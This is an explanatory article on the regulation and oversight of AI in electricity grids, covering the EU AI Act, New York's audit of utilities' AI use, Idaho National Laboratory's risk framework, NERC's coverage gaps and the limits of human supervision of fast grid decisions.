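
The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, build in logging, and let people override or stop the system. Companies that use these systems will have to assign trained people to oversee them.

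These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 through a package of amendments called the digital omnibus.

It isn't clear which grid tools the Act will cover. Its preamble describes safety components in critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A program that warns of dangerous overloads seems to fit that description, but a dispatch program may not, because a grid can't function for long without dispatch. A narrow reading could therefore leave out the tools that the grid depends on most. The Act's formal definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

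Another gap is that systems already in use before the deadline generally have to meet the obligations only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have a separate, later deadline, but a private utility could install an optimiser in mid-2027 and run it for years outside these rules. Lawyers may well disagree about whether retraining the model counts as a significant change.

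In December 2025, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia and five allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to consider whether they need AI, test it before use, keep people responsible for decisions and plan for the AI to fail safely. They say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for this equipment.

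The voluntary guidance also recommends sending data out to an AI system without giving the system a permanent connection back into the control network. An attacker who took over an outside forecasting service would then find it much harder to reach the circuit breakers, but could still send the operator a false forecast.

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published its guidance *Ethical AI Use in the Energy Sector* in May 2025. Ofgem wants companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, with more oversight where the risks are higher. The guidance creates no new legal duties. It gives companies a sensible process to follow but no test of dependence, such as a minimum number of hours they should be able to operate without an AI tool.

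### New York's inquiry

New York's Public Service Commission opened an audit of utilities' use of AI in September 2026. Electric, gas and water companies first had to file a written inventory of every use of AI in their operations, and had 60 days from 17 September to do so, Utility Dive reports. They must also disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks to judge whether they are adequate.

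The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the utilities will have to report twice a year and say what kind of model each use involves, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This is broad enough to cover a simple regression forecast and perhaps a conventional dispatch program. The definition should make the answers easier to compare than those in the IEA's survey, but the commission may receive long lists in which a few important tools are hard to spot among many trivial ones.

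Besides the "growing dependency" in Utility Dive's headline, the commission's stated concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which usually means failing when conditions change. Its chairman, Rory Christian, acknowledged the risks but said some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers, according to The News International.

The known uses are fairly modest. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. Regulators noted that National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up capacity for large new customers, and that the New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation. Utilities also predict outages and electricity use with AI. None of these descriptions includes an AI that dispatches power by itself.

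The first inventories were due by 16 November. National Grid had said it would provide one, but as of early December there seems to be no public account of what the utilities filed.

Even a complete inventory may not reveal dependence. A utility could truthfully report that it forecasts demand with machine learning without mentioning that its old forecasting program no longer works. The commission would learn more by asking how long the utility could operate without each tool, and when it last did so.

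### Sorting uses by consequence

Idaho National Laboratory's framework, published in February 2026, helps utilities decide which tools need the strongest safeguards. Jones and colleagues sort uses of AI into four levels according to what could happen if the AI fails, gives wrong results or performs badly. They separately rate how mature each technology is.

| Level | Examples | Time for people to step in |
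|---|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring equipment, predicting maintenance needs | Often weeks or months |
| Moderate | Forecasting demand and renewable output, running demand-response programmes | Usually enough for a review |
| High | Locating faults, managing distributed energy resources | Some, but sometimes very little |
| Highest | Changing protection settings, fully autonomous grid control | None before the AI acts |

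The maturity ratings are partly reassuring because both uses at the highest level are still "future state", meaning they have no significant operational deployments. But the workbook rates software for managing distributed energy resources as high-consequence and ready now, so utilities can already buy some tools whose failure could be serious.

Some of the boundaries are questionable. The workbook puts AI that controls customers' smart devices at the moderate level, partly because people oversee the combined load, but it puts software that dispatches solar panels, batteries and car chargers at the high level. Both can switch large numbers of devices, and a 700 MW fleet of chargers that stops within three seconds is a problem for the grid at either level. The workbook also rates forecasting as only moderate because people have several chances to correct it, but Duke had such chances before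 Winter Storm Elliott and didn't use them.

A utility then scores each use from 0 to 5 in nine categories and adds up the scores. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high. A tool that could cause a long, deadly blackout might score 5 for lost service, duration, safety, cost, reliability statistics and reputation. If it damaged no equipment, exposed no private data and lost no operational data, its total would be 30, which is medium risk. The workbook requires deeper analysis for medium-risk tools as well as high-risk ones, which limits the harm from this rating. It might be better to rate any tool that scores 5 for safety or lost service as high risk, whatever its total.

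The deeper analysis is probably the most useful part of the workbook. In it, staff write down what would happen if the tool became unavailable, gave wrong answers or responded too slowly, and how they would detect each failure. They also describe the worst condition the grid could reach if the AI failed completely, and the manual procedures they would then use. These answers would largely show whether the grid depends on the tool. However, utilities don't have to use the workbook, which is intended as a source of questions rather than a compliance checklist.

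### What the rules leave out

NERC's authority covers the bulk power system and excludes local distribution, where most home batteries and car chargers connect. NERC's TOP-001-6 standard applies to transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers. It doesn't list software suppliers or the companies that run virtual power plants. A company that controls 1,500 MW of household devices may have to meet a market's metering rules, but NERC's standards don't require it to have a backup control centre just because it controls that much power.

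Tools outside the control room can also be overlooked. A vendor's demand forecast may determine which power stations run tomorrow, even though the vendor has no direct connection to the grid. The utility remains responsible for the result but may know little about how the model works. For contracts with AI vendors, Jones and colleagues point utilities to NERC's supply-chain standard. That standard deals with cybersecurity, but a forecast can be badly wrong even if no one has tampered with it.

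Cloud services are harder to regulate one utility at a time, because ten utilities might each have a sound reason to use the same provider without necessarily knowing that the others use it too. NERC's new rules for data centres don't solve this either, because they mostly address how data centres behave as large electricity customers.

Financial regulators in Europe have gone further. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let them directly oversee technology companies that many banks rely on. There seems to be no equivalent for suppliers of grid software. A regulator could start by checking how many utilities share the same suppliers. New York's twice-yearly reports would be a convenient place to collect the names.

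### Should a person always have the final say?

Much of the official guidance recommends keeping people in charge. Jones and colleagues describe AI as an assistant that supports human judgment, and the cyber agencies want people to remain responsible for decisions. This makes sense because operators answer for what happens on the grid, and they sometimes know things the software doesn't, such as what a neighbouring control room has just told them by phone. They can also refuse a plan that looks absurd, even if they can't tell which input is wrong.

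The main objection to human supervision is that nobody can supervise decisions made in seconds. The final collapse of the grid in Spain and Portugal took about half a minute. Slower decisions can still be too numerous to check. If a dispatch program sends instructions to 300 power plants every five minutes, a person approving them all would have one second for each. Automation bias makes careful checking even less likely.

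Ben Green made a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. He concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it can make flawed software look safe. His evidence came from government decisions about people rather than control rooms, where operators have more training. But a grid operator with one second to respond could just as easily be blamed for a decision they had no real chance to make.

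For the fastest actions, people can still decide in advance what the software may do. Engineers already choose the settings for grid relays, and nobody approves each operation. But they can choose badly, as with the relay settings in 2003. A learned controller is harder to approve in advance than a relay setting, but engineers can set firm limits on it and specify when it must hand over to a simpler system.

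Decisions that allow a minute or two need a rule for what happens if the operator doesn't respond. Suppose a program proposes cutting off 200 MW for an hour to prevent a cascade. A needless cut would cost customers $2 million, but failing to make a necessary one would cost $1 billion. If p is the probability that the cut is necessary, going ahead is cheaper on average when

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 2

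This holds whenever p is above about 0.2%. On these figures, the program should act unless someone stops it, even if most of its warnings are false. The answer could differ for an action that splits the grid into islands, because doing that by mistake might cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

Being able to stop an AI system is useful only if stopping it is safe. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. That state is harder to define for a grid than for a factory robot. If a fleet of batteries is supplying 500 MW and an operator switches off its controller, the grid could lose all 500 MW at once, as if a power station had tripped. A better stop button would switch the batteries to a simple local rule and reduce their output over 15 minutes, about 33 MW a minute, while other plants took over.
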